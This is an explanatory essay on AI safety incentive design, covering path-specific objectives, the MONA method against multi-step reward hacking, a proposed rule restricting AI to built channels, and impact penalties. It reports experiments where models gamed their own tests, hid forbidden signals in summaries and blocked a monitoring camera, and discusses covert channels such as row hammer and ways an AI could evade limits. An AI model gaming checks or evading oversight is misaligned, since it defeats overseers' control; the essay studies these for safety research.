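An ordinary system shows the inflammatory article, while a system with the path-specific objective shows the balanced one because it gets no credit for the extra second clicks. The designers don't have to specify which tastes are desirable or how bad it is to change them.

An impact penalty would give the system a reason to keep the user's tastes close to a baseline, which could lead to interference or offsetting. The path-specific score doesn't depend on how the system changes the user's tastes, so the system gains nothing by changing them, preserving them or changing them back.

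To calculate the score, designers must estimate how the delicate state would have developed by default. The paper suggests three methods:

- A policy baseline simulates the world under a trusted default policy.
- A state baseline uses a rule for how the delicate state usually changes, without simulating any policy.
- A fixed state assumes that the delicate state stays as it is now.

The paper describes the policy baseline as the most principled, but it needs a good simulator. With any of these methods, the estimate must not depend on the action being scored; otherwise the incentive returns. Real-world experiments can't supply the score for tasks that last more than one step, because nobody can observe a user who has read the inflammatory article but has the tastes of someone who hasn't. In a simulator, designers can set the user's tastes directly.

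### The person on the path

The paper tests the method in a small world where an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. Taking the long route earns a reward of 1. The short route earns 10, but a person standing beside a river is blocking it. The agent can push the person into the river and then take the short route. Pushing earns no reward in itself, and walking into the person achieves nothing.

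An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way, which scores 10 in total. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and scores its plans as if the person will stay on the path. Barging and then taking the short way scores 0, because the person is assumed to be still in the way. The long way scores 1, so the agent takes it.

If the person has already fallen into the river by accident, the fixed-state estimate keeps them there. The short way is then open, so the agent takes it and earns a reward of 10. To test this, the researchers gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random on each step. It sometimes barged by mistake and then took the short way, and its average reward was 1.43. When the researchers also counted a hidden penalty of 11 for barging, the agent averaged 0.9, compared with −1 for the ordinary agent.

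This agent behaves much as the commenter wanted Taylor's agent to behave, since it responds to changes in the delicate state without trying to cause them. It would get no credit for the result of an accident, so it has no reason to arrange one, but it also has no reason to help the person out of the water. Designers who want the agent to rescue people have to reward it for doing so, and the method was supposed to make that kind of reward unnecessary.

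### A simulated recommender

The paper's larger experiment used an existing simulation of content recommendation, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Twenty groups of users each had a small neural network that chose articles and learned to predict clicks. Users visited more often after clicking, and all users became more interested in whatever type of article they saw. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful networks replaced the least successful ones.

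This replacement step favours networks whose users have become easy to predict. The researchers therefore calculated each network's success as if its users' tastes had developed by default. For the policy baseline, they simulated random recommendations. For the state baseline, they assumed that each user's favourite topic became slightly more attractive at every step. For the fixed state, they used the users' original tastes. They didn't treat loyalty as delicate, because they considered it acceptable for a network to earn it by giving good recommendations.

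Over 2,000 steps and 100 runs, all three versions slowed the change in users' tastes, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. The recommendations stayed about as accurate, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. An older method, which kept moving the networks between groups of users, reduced the change at first but eventually increased it.

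The users' tastes still changed. This happened even when a program with no goal picked articles at random, because users in this simulation always grow fonder of what they see. Accurate recommendations change tastes faster than random ones because they show people the same topics more often. The experiment gives the method modest support. The method removed one cause of the change with little downside, but only in a simulation where the researchers knew exactly how articles affect tastes.

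### Harm that nobody has a reason to cause

A path-specific objective is safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that an agent with no reason to influence it is unlikely to damage it by accident. The paper compares such a state to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but withstands careless handling.

The two-article example shows what goes wrong without stability. Suppose the inflammatory article has a 0.6 chance of a first click instead of 0.4. If the user's tastes are held as they would be under the default, it now scores 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, and the balanced article still scores 1.0. The system shows the inflammatory article because it is more likely to get the first click, and the user's tastes change just as much as if the system had set out to change them.

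The method also wouldn't save the vase in the robot's path, because breaking it is a side effect of crossing the room, not a means of doing so. The straight path is still two moves shorter when the robot scores it as if the vase will stay intact, so the robot would still take it. Impact measures and path-specific objectives therefore address different problems, and a designer worried about both accidents and manipulation would need a method for each.

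Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, examine a game company's AI that chooses opponents for a player and profits from what the player buys. A match can also teach the player about the game, and the designers don't want the AI to manipulate that knowledge. Removing the AI's incentive to manipulate it works if the player's knowledge is unrelated to the AI's other ways of making money, but otherwise the AI may still change that knowledge systematically, even though it gains nothing from the change.

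Designers can't prove that a state is stable by collecting harmless examples, because a single harmful one would show that it isn't. A delicate state is by definition one that some behaviour can harm, so it can only be stable against the behaviour an agent is likely to show. Designers may not know what that behaviour is before they train the agent. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest that stability is a reasonable assumption for a reward program that designers can isolate, and for political beliefs, which already withstand pressure from many directions. The second example is less convincing, because in their own simulation people's tastes change with whatever they see.

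### Earlier proposals as special cases

Several older methods each choose a delicate state and score the agent as if it couldn't affect that state. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* restates them in its own terms.

| Method | Delicate state | What the score assumes about it |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor's formula | the chosen channel | it responds to the agent's usual policy, not to the action being scored |
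| Decoupled approval | the process that produces the reward | it responds to a separate action drawn from the agent's own policy |
| Counterfactual rewards | the reward function | it is what it would have been under a default policy |
| Frozen preference model | the user's preferences | they stay as they were when the designers recorded them |

In decoupled approval, the agent takes one action and receives feedback on another, so an action that corrupts the feedback doesn't benefit from the corruption. An agent that learns its reward function from people might steer them towards teaching it an easier goal. Counterfactual rewards remove this incentive by giving the agent the reward function people would have taught it under the default policy.

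To use a frozen preference model, designers train a model of what a user likes, stop updating it, and reward the recommender for the clicks the model predicts. Everitt and colleagues proposed this because the user's later opinions then don't affect the reward, so no path from the recommender's posts to its reward runs through them. *Discovering Agents* (2022) challenges this reasoning. It tests for goal-directed influence by asking whether a system would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. On one plausible reading, the recommender would adapt to a change in how its posts influence people, so it may still influence them in a goal-directed way. This could happen if, for example, the designers built the model from data on how people react to posts. The path test uses a diagram of a single decision, which may leave out how the system was trained.

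All these methods need designers to identify the delicate state. The agent can still use anything they leave out as a means to its goal.

### Cutting off everything after the next step

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", avoids this choice by removing the incentive to influence any later state. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed it to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. They focused on hacks that take several steps, such as disabling a monitor and then doing something the monitor would have caught.

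Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it, so an early step can become attractive because it makes a later hack possible. MONA credits an action only with the rewards for that step:

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_{a}\,\big[\,r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a)\,\big]$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate task reward and $r^A$ is approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a model or a written rule. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only because the overseer approves each step. Farquhar and colleagues use the path test to prove that the agent has a control incentive on its immediate state and the rewards for that step, but on no later state or reward. An ordinary agent may have an incentive to control all of these states and rewards.

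The MONA paper also compares its method with imitating an expert. If approval equals the return the expert would expect after each action, an agent that optimises the MONA objective perfectly achieves at least as high a return as the expert. The agent can therefore do better than its overseer, although it usually does worse than ordinary training would allow.

### Writing the tests and then the code

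In the main experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, solved Python problems in two steps. In the first, it wrote ten tests for the problem, and a second copy of the model scored each test for validity and correctness, but not for whether the tests covered the problem. In the second, it wrote code and earned a reward for the share of its own tests that the code passed, minus a small penalty for the code's length. The researchers used 649 of the 1,149 problems for training and the other 500 for evaluation.

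The hack is to write correct but trivial tests and then trivial code that passes them. In the experiment, the score for the tests has a weight of 0.1. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both get a full score, and the code passes 70% of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training rewards writing thorough tests with 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 and trivial tests with 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, so the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA rewards both with 0.1, so the model has no incentive to prefer trivial tests.

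Both methods used the same rewards, with ten training runs each. With ordinary training, the model scored higher on its own tests and lower on the researchers' hidden ones. With MONA, the result was the reverse. After about 500 training steps, both models were given a list-sorting problem. The ordinary model wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote code that sorted the list.

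This is good evidence that the hack came from passing credit back to the first step, since the rewards were otherwise identical. It is weaker evidence about how capable models behave in ordinary use. Gemini 1.5 Flash was already good at these problems, so to leave room for improvement, the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions. The MONA model also wasn't rewarded for writing tests that covered the problem well. It probably wrote broader tests because it already tended to, and nothing in training discouraged it.

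### How much the overseer may look at results

A second experiment shows why approval has to come from the overseer's judgment of a step and not from the step's results. The model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only its summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always matched the "correct" decision, while cash flow matched it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, but not with MONA, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances more favourably than those of an otherwise identical English applicant.

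Farquhar and colleagues then changed how they calculated approval. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let it decide on the loan, and used the result as approval for the summary. The hack returned, even though training still optimized only one step at a time, because summaries with a hidden signal led to better-scoring decisions. If the overseer waits for the real outcome of every action before giving approval, MONA becomes the same as ordinary training.

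In a gridworld experiment, researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent was trained to look. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera ends the episode, but the agent can block the camera and push in two boxes. Agents trained to look further ahead blocked the camera more often. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task at all.

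Heath (2026) re-examined this gridworld in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. In the original project's released data, the ordinary agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases. The MONA agent never did this, and it behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases. Its approval was perfect because it was calculated from a policy that already solved the task correctly. Heath replaced this with approval learned from examples. His best agent trained this way also never blocked the camera to score twice, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it may not have learned enough to cheat or to complete the task. The pilot leaves open whether learned approval can make an agent both useful and safe.

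### What one step can still do

MONA doesn't prevent a hack that takes a single step. In the coding experiment, the model could have written code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough for the overseer to judge, which becomes difficult if a very capable agent can do serious harm in one step. MONA also doesn't completely rule out longer hacks. If preparing for a hack happens to score well by itself, the agent may prepare for it by accident and then find that the hack is only one step away. This is another instance of the stability problem. Farquhar and colleagues think such accidents are much less dangerous than an agent that searches for hacks.

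Overseers who approve only what they understand will also reject some brilliant plans. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a winning move that experts first took for a mistake, and an agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They proposed it for later systems whose strategies people can't evaluate.

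*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, lists MONA as one way to limit how hard a system optimises, and says that most of the others remain untested on frontier systems. It also warns that a very powerful agent could still exploit the approval. The path test reveals the same risk, because approval is one of the rewards the agent still has an incentive to control. An agent that can persuade its overseer that a bad step is good can earn the reward with that step alone.

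## Allowing optimisation only through channels built to carry it

Path-specific objectives require designers to name the part of the world they want to protect. Donald Hobson, a mathematics graduate who writes on LessWrong, suggested a rule that doesn't require this. His rule allows an AI to exert optimisation only through channels that people have optimised to convey it. Optimisation here means steering the world towards outcomes the AI prefers. Hobson posted the idea in a short comment, probably in 2023, and labelled it an "alignment crazy idea". He hoped to turn it into mathematics, but had only what he called a fuzzy intuition.

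Hobson compares the rule to water that flows through pipes but doesn't escape through leaks. In his example, an AI controls a robot. Engineers designed the robot's wires and motors to turn commands into movement, so the AI may use them. The AI could also exploit row hammer, an effect in which rapidly and repeatedly reading one row of a computer's memory cells causes electrical interference that can change the data in neighbouring rows. This could let the AI alter data it has no permission to write. Nobody designed memory chips to work this way, so Hobson's rule forbids the AI from using the effect.

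A list of permitted actions wouldn't stop this attack, because reading memory is an ordinary permitted action. A list of forbidden effects would stop it only if somebody had already thought of the attack. Hobson's test depends on where a route came from, so it would also exclude accidental routes that nobody has discovered yet. Designers wouldn't have to set a penalty weight either, because the test doesn't depend on the size of the effect.

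Like path-specific objectives, the rule does not protect the vase in the robot's path, because the robot breaks it while using its wires and motors as their designers intended.

### Viruses, shockwaves and DNA printers

The forum user TekhneMakre asked Hobson what a channel is, and how anyone could detect that it had been optimised to convey optimisation. Hobson had no definition, but said he was looking for a concept of optimisation in a particular place as solid as the existing concept of information in a particular place. An engineer can calculate how much information a cable carries, but there is no agreed way to calculate how much optimisation it carries.

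TekhneMakre also pointed out that evolution, like people, optimises things, including viruses, so the rule might allow an AI to modify a virus to kill everyone. Restricting the rule to channels that humans optimised would exclude this, but TekhneMakre thought it would make the property much harder to define. Hobson replied that viruses are optimised to spread, not to kill all humans, and that an AI modifying one would be improving an already highly optimised object, not acting through a channel. TekhneMakre answered that a virus's machinery for entering cells is a channel, because evolution shaped it to let the viral genome change what those cells do. Hobson conceded that this was probably right, but added that the AI could reach this machinery only through a channel that a person had deliberately built, so it couldn't invent its own DNA printer.

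This defence works only until people build the connection. Laboratories can already order DNA by sending a sequence to a commercial supplier, so an AI with access to the order form would have a route from text to genes that people built on purpose. It's unclear how the rule applies if people build a DNA printer from the AI's design, because they would have built the channel deliberately but the AI's optimisation would have shaped it. Forbidding such devices would also forbid many of the useful inventions people might want from an AI, while permitting them would let the AI add to its own permitted routes.

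TekhneMakre's last question was whether someone who sets off a nuclear bomb is optimising through the air, which carries the shockwave. If not, the definition leaves out many physical effects. If so, the rule forbids those effects, since the air wasn't built to carry optimisation, and TekhneMakre asked how such a restricted system could still do anything decisive. Hobson thought that whether the bomb counted as optimising through the air depended on why the AI wanted the shockwave, and in many cases he had no clear intuition either way.

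The same difficulty arises with much gentler effects. A voice assistant's speech reaches its owner through the air, and a robot that drops litter into a bin relies on gravity. To permit these actions, the rule has to allow particular uses of a medium rather than the medium as a whole. The assistant could then talk to its owner, but it couldn't use its loudspeaker to cause errors in a nearby hard disk by vibrating it.

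Hobson didn't directly answer the question about decisive action. An AI following his rule could still have an enormous effect where people had already built the means for it, such as the laser in Armstrong's comet example. The rule is much more restrictive when a task requires a new kind of tool.

### Legitimate and covert channels

Computer security has an older version of this problem. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. The customer wants the program to do its job without passing the data to its owner. Lampson sorts the possible leaks into three kinds:

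- Storage channels are places, such as files, where the program can leave data for another program to read.
- Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce. For example, the owner receives a copy of the customer's bill, and the program can encode data in the amount.
- Covert channels are not intended to carry information at all. For example, the program can vary how heavily it uses the computer, and the owner can read the message from changes in the speed of another program.

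Row hammer resembles a covert channel because both are side effects of how the hardware works. Lampson's categories and Hobson's rule both depend on what designers intended, and intentions can be hard to classify. Lampson describes a lock that prevents one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. A program can send a message by opening and closing files in a pattern, because another program can detect which files are locked. Engineers built the lock to let one program make another wait, not to let it send messages. A formal version of Hobson's rule would have to specify whether a route built for one kind of influence may carry another.

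Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in even a moderately complex system, but his solution required designers to list the channels and block each one. Hobson's rule would remove the need for a list only if the AI, or something that checks its plans, could judge the origin of each route as it came up.

Blocking is also difficult because small leaks matter. Lampson notes that a program can send data reliably through any nonzero effect on the computer's performance, however small, if it sends the data slowly and in a suitable code. A running AI always draws power and warms its processor, so designers can't require it to have no effect outside its approved channels. Hobson's rule would have to permit these effects while forbidding the AI to steer anything through them. Whether the AI has broken the rule then depends on how it chose its actions as well as on their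 physical effects.

### Routes that nobody meant to build

Hobson considered the composition of channels a bigger flaw than viruses. One person builds a channel from A to B, another builds one from B to C, and so on, until there is a channel from A to Z that nobody wants or knows about. For example, one person decides that an AI should have access to the internet, and another, who runs a programming website, decides that anyone on the internet may run code there. The AI can then run any code it likes on someone else's computer, although nobody decided that it should. Hobson wasn't sure whether this counted as a failure of his design, and said he couldn't get a clear picture without the mathematics.

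It does look like a failure of the rule as he stated it, because every link passes the test. Checking each link separately therefore doesn't help, and there are far too many complete routes to check. Suppose people have built three links at each of ten stages, and any link can connect to any link at the next stage. Those thirty links form $3^{10}$, or 59,049, complete routes.

The rule could instead require that somebody intended the complete route. But people often build general-purpose systems for others to use in ways the builders never thought of. The owner of the programming website, for example, wanted strangers to run code there. If that general intention is enough, the rule permits the AI's route through the website. If the rule requires a more specific intention, it may prevent the AI from doing something as ordinary as emailing a new customer, because nobody planned that particular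 connection.

Lampson's transitivity rule suggests another approach. If a confined program calls a program that the customer doesn't trust, the second program must be confined too. In Hobson's example, the website would have to run the AI's code under the same restrictions as the AI. Lampson could rely on a supervisor, the central part of an operating system, to enforce such restrictions on one computer, but the internet as a whole has no supervisor, and the website's owner may not know that the code came from an AI. The approach also fails when the next recipient is a person, because nobody can confine a person the way an operating system confines a program.

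### Persuasion through a permitted channel

People build a question-answering AI's text channel so that its words can influence what they think and do. Hobson's rule therefore permits the AI to use this channel, which has the same origin whether it carries good advice or manipulation.

In a comment on social manipulation in *All of Donald Hobson's Comments + Replies*, Hobson points out that nobody can persuade a rock, however much smarter than the rock they are, because only something with a sufficiently complex structure can be convinced. A reader's mind is therefore part of the channel, and the rule might also cover it. An AI could then appeal to the reader's ability to follow an argument, which teachers deliberately developed, but couldn't exploit the reader's weakness for flattery, which is more like interference between memory cells. However, advertisers and propagandists have also deliberately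 refined ways of exploiting such weaknesses, and many manipulative techniques would therefore pass a test based on whether a channel was deliberately developed.

Lampson's remedy for legitimate channels is to let the customer determine everything that goes into them. The customer can work out the bill in advance from the program's published prices, so the amount no longer depends on anything the program chooses. This wouldn't work for an AI that gives advice, because a user who could determine the answer in advance would have no reason to ask.

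Lampson also mentions the weaker remedy of restricting the form of the bill so that it can leak only a few bits or tens of bits. Designers could limit an AI's answers in the same way, since a short answer leaves less room for manipulation than a long one. But a single bit can still do great harm, as with the button that cuts the electricity to a million houses.

Persuasion also makes the composition problem worse. If an AI persuades someone to give it a password, connect two systems or build new equipment, it gains a route that a person deliberately created. The rule then protects people only from routes that the AI can't persuade anyone to create.

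### What a formal version would need

A formal version of the rule would have to measure how much optimisation passes through each part of the world, and determine whether people shaped that part for the purpose. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, offers a starting point. He measures optimisation by how unlikely the result would have been without it:

$$\text{optimisation power}=\log_2\frac{1}{P(\text{an outcome at least as good})}$$

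$P$ is the probability without any optimisation, and "good" refers to the preferences of whatever is doing the optimising. Suppose a robot wants a ball to land in one particular bin out of 16, and without the robot the ball would be equally likely to land in any of them. Getting it into the right bin takes $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits of optimisation.

Yudkowsky adds that a device, such as a Toyota Corolla, can also count as optimised if it is useful for some further purpose. This suggests a way to test a channel. Suppose only one in a million random arrangements of the robot's wiring would carry commands to the motors as well as the actual one does. The wiring then has about 20 bits of optimisation as a channel for commands. Now suppose half of all memory chips that store data as well as the actual one have at least as much interference between their cells. The interference then has only 1 bit of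 optimisation as a channel for influence. A threshold between 1 and 20 bits would permit the wires and forbid row hammer.

However, this result depends on comparing the chip only with other chips that store data equally well. Compared with random lumps of silicon, a chip with millions of tightly packed cells is extraordinarily rare and extraordinarily good at carrying this kind of interference, so row hammer would pass easily. The designers have to know what else the chip is for before they can tell that the interference is an accident.

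Yudkowsky acknowledges a related problem with inferring preferences. If 30 coin flips produce a random-looking sequence, an observer can't tell from the sequence alone that no mind wanted it. He answers that the observer should assume an optimiser only if doing so improves predictions enough to justify the extra assumption. One commenter argued that the observer should consider how probable the result would be with an optimiser as well as without one. If any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimiser, even though it would happen by chance only once in 1,024 times. The same reasoning could help to identify accidental channels, since a route that carries commands slowly and with many errors probably wasn't designed to carry them.

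Information theory can also help detect leaks. Suppose the AI chooses one of 16 commands, and we compare it with a device that picks one at random. If the AI always sends the same command, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions is 4 bits. If the wire delivers this command half the time and a random one otherwise, the divergence at the far end is about 1.17 bits. A standard theorem guarantees that the divergence can't increase along a chain of stages, provided the AI affects each stage only through the one before. So if the divergence is larger at a motor than on the wire that controls it, some of the AI's influence must have reached the motor by another route. But the test can miss a leak that doesn't raise the motor's divergence above the wire's. The designer also has to choose a suitable baseline, because the divergence is infinite if the AI is compared with an idle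 one that never sends a command.

mattmacdermott (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, compares the search for a good measure to the state of information theory before Claude Shannon defined information in bits. The proposals reviewed there have faults of their own. With one of them, adding an imaginary terrible outcome that has no chance of happening can make the measured optimisation as low as one likes. *Order-theoretic optimization* takes a more abstract approach, using the mathematics of ordering to define optimisation in the hope of proving theorems that apply to many AI systems. A better definition would help with the first part of Hobson's rule, but it wouldn't by itself determine what people built a channel for.

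Optimisation may also have no clear location. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of target states, even if disturbed on the way. For example, a team of builders will still finish a house if someone removes a few walls overnight. When a robot moves a vase, the robot clearly optimises and the vase is what it acts on, but a growing tree has no such division. Flint argues that it often makes no sense to ask which part of a system is optimising. A person can't earn money without a working liver, but that doesn't mean the liver is optimising for money.

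A rule that traces optimisation through particular parts can't simply look for the parts an AI needs, because the robot also needs its power cable and the air that cools its processor. Flint's concept of retargetability, which is how easily a small change can give a system a new target, suggests a better test. A tester could make a tiny change to the robot's memory so that it carries the vase somewhere else, then see which other parts behave differently. The signals in the motor wires would change with the destination, while the power cable would behave much as before. But the movement of air around the vase would also change, so the tester would still need to separate the routes the robot uses to move the vase from side effects like this one.

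In another comment, about shutdown buttons, Hobson proposed a test that comes closer to making this distinction. Designers run several copies of an AI that are identical except for an unshakeable belief about some fact. If the copies choose different actions, the AI is using that fact in its plans, and the system shuts down. For example, one copy is certain that the password to a door is 1234, and another that it is 5678. If they choose different actions, at least one of them is trying to open the door. Hobson noted that the test fails if climbing out of a window is easier, because both copies will then choose the window.

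Designers could apply this test to row hammer by making one copy believe that repeated reading alters neighbouring memory cells and another believe that it doesn't. If both choose the same actions, their plans probably don't depend on the interference. The test could produce a false alarm, for instance if the copy that believes in the interference reads its memory more slowly to protect its own data. Designers also have to know about row hammer before they can test for it, so they lose the main advantage of Hobson's rule, which was to exclude routes nobody had thought of.

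## Deciding which effects count as influence

To apply either Hobson's rule or the impact penalties, designers must decide which of an agent's effects count as its influence. A robot that carries a box across a room also warms its motors, stirs the air and wears down the carpet. Designers want to ignore nearly all such effects but still count a vase that the robot breaks.

### Small causes with large effects

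Arbital points out that even twitching a thumb has a tiny gravitational effect on atoms on the other side of the galaxy, so an agent can't leave anything completely unaffected. Most of these effects stay small, but in a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny differences soon grow into large ones.

Suppose a hurricane will hit one of ten coasts next year, each equally likely. A robot that carries a box stirs the air enough to change which coast the hurricane hits, but nobody can predict how. A far more capable agent could steer the hurricane to a coast of its choice. The table compares both with a baseline in which the agent stands still.

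| Agent's action | Chance that the hurricane hits a different coast than in the baseline | Largest change in the probability of any coast |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 0 |
| Carry a box | 0.9 | 0 |
| Steer the hurricane to the first coast | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A measure that compares particular futures gives the box and the steered hurricane the same penalty, so the agent has no reason to prefer an accidental hurricane to a planned one. Comparing the probabilities that the agent predicts, as Armstrong and Levinstein do, distinguishes the two cases and is the best general answer so far. Researchers have steered a hurricane in computer simulations, using small disturbances applied days earlier to move its track away from a city.

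However, what counts as predictable depends on the agent. If a better forecaster knows that carrying the box will send the hurricane to the seventh coast instead of the third, the harmless errand has a large impact again. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans describe the result as an "inaction incentive", where the agent does nothing unless λ is so low that the penalty may not prevent real damage. They add that the problem is worst when the environment is sensitive to actions an agent needs for almost any task, such as moving. If it is sensitive only to actions like firing a weapon, a large penalty does little harm.

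Arbital describes how an impact penalty could appear to work during training and later fail, surprising its designers. During training, the AI may have a simple model of the world in which most of its actions affect only a few things. Once it learns enough physics to see that every action affects everything, the penalty no longer distinguishes between its plans.

Designers could limit how well the agent predicts the consequences of its actions. Krakovna once called this the easiest solution she could see, though she thought it would clearly make the agent less useful. Lindner and colleagues reject it because an agent has to foresee side effects to avoid them. An agent penalized only for what it predicts also has a reason not to find out what its plans will do.

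Predictability also depends on what the agent measures. Suppose a poison will kill 100 people, chosen at random from a million. Each person's risk of death rises by only 0.0001, so a measure that checks people one by one records almost no effect, while a measure that includes the total number of deaths records 100.

Measuring only totals can also miss harm. Filan's forum post *test cases for impact regularisation methods* describes an AI that has to cool a data centre, where anything it does will create some hurricanes and prevent others. The AI could keep the number of hurricanes the same but direct them all at industrial countries, which would then emit less greenhouse gas. The harm comes from where the hurricanes strike, which the total doesn't show. Designers therefore can't solve the problem of chaos by always using individual details or always using totals.

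### The choice of variables

Even without chaos, the size of a change depends on how someone describes it. A measure that counts how many molecules end up in a different place would score opening a window at least as high as killing the person in the room, since either event soon leaves nearly all the air in the room arranged differently. A measure that counts living people would score the window at 0 and the death at 1. Even counting every molecule equally, which may look neutral, is a choice of weights, and it gives almost no weight to a human life.

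Armstrong and Levinstein's coarse graining leaves out individual molecules and keeps broader variables. This helps in one of Filan's *test cases for impact regularisation methods*, where an AI can cool its data centre normally or start an ice age. Either choice changes the position of just about every air molecule on Earth. Filan suggests tracking the average momentum in each region instead of the momentum of individual molecules, which would reveal the ice age.

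But a coarse description can also miss effects that kill people. A few grams of poisonous gas could kill someone in a room while hardly changing its temperature or pressure. To count the gas but not harmless draughts, the designers have to know that people breathe the air. Lindner and colleagues note that an advanced AI might benefit from changing its own variables to make better predictions, so the designers may also lose control of the description.

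Lindner and colleagues give an example in which a sensible-seeming variable leads to the wrong choice. An AI runs a chemical plant and can choose between two reactions. It earns reward for its output, minus a penalty for the mass of waste it releases.

| Reaction | Output | Waste | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 2 tonnes, toxic | 10 − 2λ |
| Second | 10 | 5 tonnes, oxygen | 10 − 5λ |

The first reaction scores higher for every λ above zero, and no setting makes the AI choose the harmless one. If λ is above 5, the plant stands idle. The remedy is to give toxic waste more weight than oxygen, which requires a judgment about what harms people. A penalty on any change would also discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so at no cost.

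In attainable utility preservation, designers face the same choice when they pick the auxiliary rewards. Lindner and colleagues say that these rewards could reflect how much people mind different side effects, but a mistake in them is the kind of mistake that impact measures were supposed to make less dangerous.

### Consequences of the task

Suppose designers have a good description of the world and a way to ignore chaos. If an AI then cures cancer, the description will show that more people are alive, hospitals earn less and patients are making plans for next year. These changes are large and predictable, and the task was only to cure the disease. In an extreme case of offsetting described on Arbital, an AI reduces its penalty by killing enough people to keep the annual number of deaths constant.

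If the penalty exempts every consequence of the task, it also exempts the self-replicating paint in Arbital's example of painting cars pink. Arbital suggests looking at how common each consequence is among the possible ways of doing the task. If there are twenty ways to paint the cars, their owners will notice the colour in all twenty, but the paint will replicate in only one. The penalty could then cover only the unusual consequences.

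This idea is attractive because it doesn't seem to require anyone to judge the consequences. But the result depends on how people count the ways of painting a car. Spraying by hand might count as one way, or as a thousand if each choice of nozzle is counted separately. Common consequences can also be bad. Arbital gives the example of an AI that has to shut down a nuclear power plant. The owners would want it to release as little radiation as possible, not the typical amount for such shutdowns.

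Another approach is to consider the agent's reasons. An effect is intended if the agent acts in order to bring it about, either as its goal or as a means to its goal. An effect is foreseen if the agent predicts it but would act the same way without it. An effect is merely caused if the agent neither aims at it nor predicts it. Designers can test for intent by asking whether the agent would still prefer its plan if the effect would be the same whatever the agent did. The test for a control incentive is similar.

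The table applies these distinctions to the AI that cures cancer.

| Effect | The agent's relation to it | Do people want the AI to avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Patients recover | intended, as the goal | no |
| The AI takes over a laboratory's computers to run its tests | intended, as a means | yes |
| Hospitals earn less | foreseen | no |
| The factory that makes the drug pollutes a river | foreseen | yes |
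| A storm hits a different town years later | merely caused | nobody can tell |

Penalizing the AI only for effects it intends as means would stop it from taking over the computers, but not from polluting the river. Penalizing it for every effect it foresees would protect the river, but would also give it a reason to keep hospitals' income up. The lost income and the pollution are both predictable results that the AI doesn't need. Even a complete account of its intentions wouldn't separate them, because they differ only in whether people object to them.

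Judging influence by intentions may also permit too much. In *Test Cases for Impact Regularisation Methods*, Filan questions Armstrong and Levinstein's view that an AI may serve a voter biscuits that happen to swing an election. An AI allowed to influence many such close calls could push important parts of the world in an unwanted direction. In a variation that Armstrong suggested to him, the AI can change the vote by making a breakfast so good that nobody else could produce it. Filan leans towards having the AI make an ordinary breakfast instead, which makes him doubt that serving the biscuits is acceptable either.

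### Whether a measure can do without human values

Each of these problems ends with a judgment about what people care about. Rohin Shah turned this pattern into a general argument in the discussion of a 2018 forum post by Turner, an early proposal of attainable utility preservation. Shah argued that it is hard for an impact measure to have three properties at once:

- objectivity, which means that it doesn't depend on human values;
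- safety, which means that it prevents every catastrophic plan;
- usefulness, which means that the AI can still do what people need.

It is easy to get any two of objectivity, safety and usefulness. If the agent's goal has a value between 0 and 1, a penalty of 1.01 on everything except doing nothing is objective and safe, but the agent never acts. Having no penalty is objective and leaves the agent useful, but it isn't safe. A penalty based on a complete and correct description of human values would make the agent safe and useful, but it wouldn't be objective, and designers who had such a description could use it as the reward.

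It is hard to have all three because a useful plan and a catastrophic one can be about the same size. In the chemical plant, a measure that can't distinguish oxygen from poison has to permit both or forbid both. The three properties may still be compatible, since every catastrophe might have some feature that useful plans lack and that a formula could detect without information about human values. Shah said he hadn't proved his claim, but he wanted the designer of any new measure to explain how it escapes the argument. As a test, he proposed asking an agent to design a robot to care for the elderly. He thought Turner's agent either couldn't do this or could also carry out some catastrophic plan, partly because the design might help people build a dangerous AI.

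Turner replied that it is hard to tell "it can't be done" from "I don't see how to do it", and that beliefs of this kind had already held back work on impact measures. He also thought his method would pick up some human values indirectly, without anyone having to put people's wishes into the formula. If people are likely to switch the agent off after an action they dislike, that action reduces what the agent expects to achieve and so gets a larger penalty.

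Shah answered that the more this effect matters, the less objective the method is. It also works only when people notice what the agent is doing and can still stop it, which is when they least need an impact measure. Turner later said that Shah's three properties were roughly the right requirements. Turner's conjecture that catastrophes come from gaining power can be read as an attempt to find a feature that separates catastrophes from useful work, though Krakovna's example of the escaped virus suggests that the conjecture doesn't cover every case.

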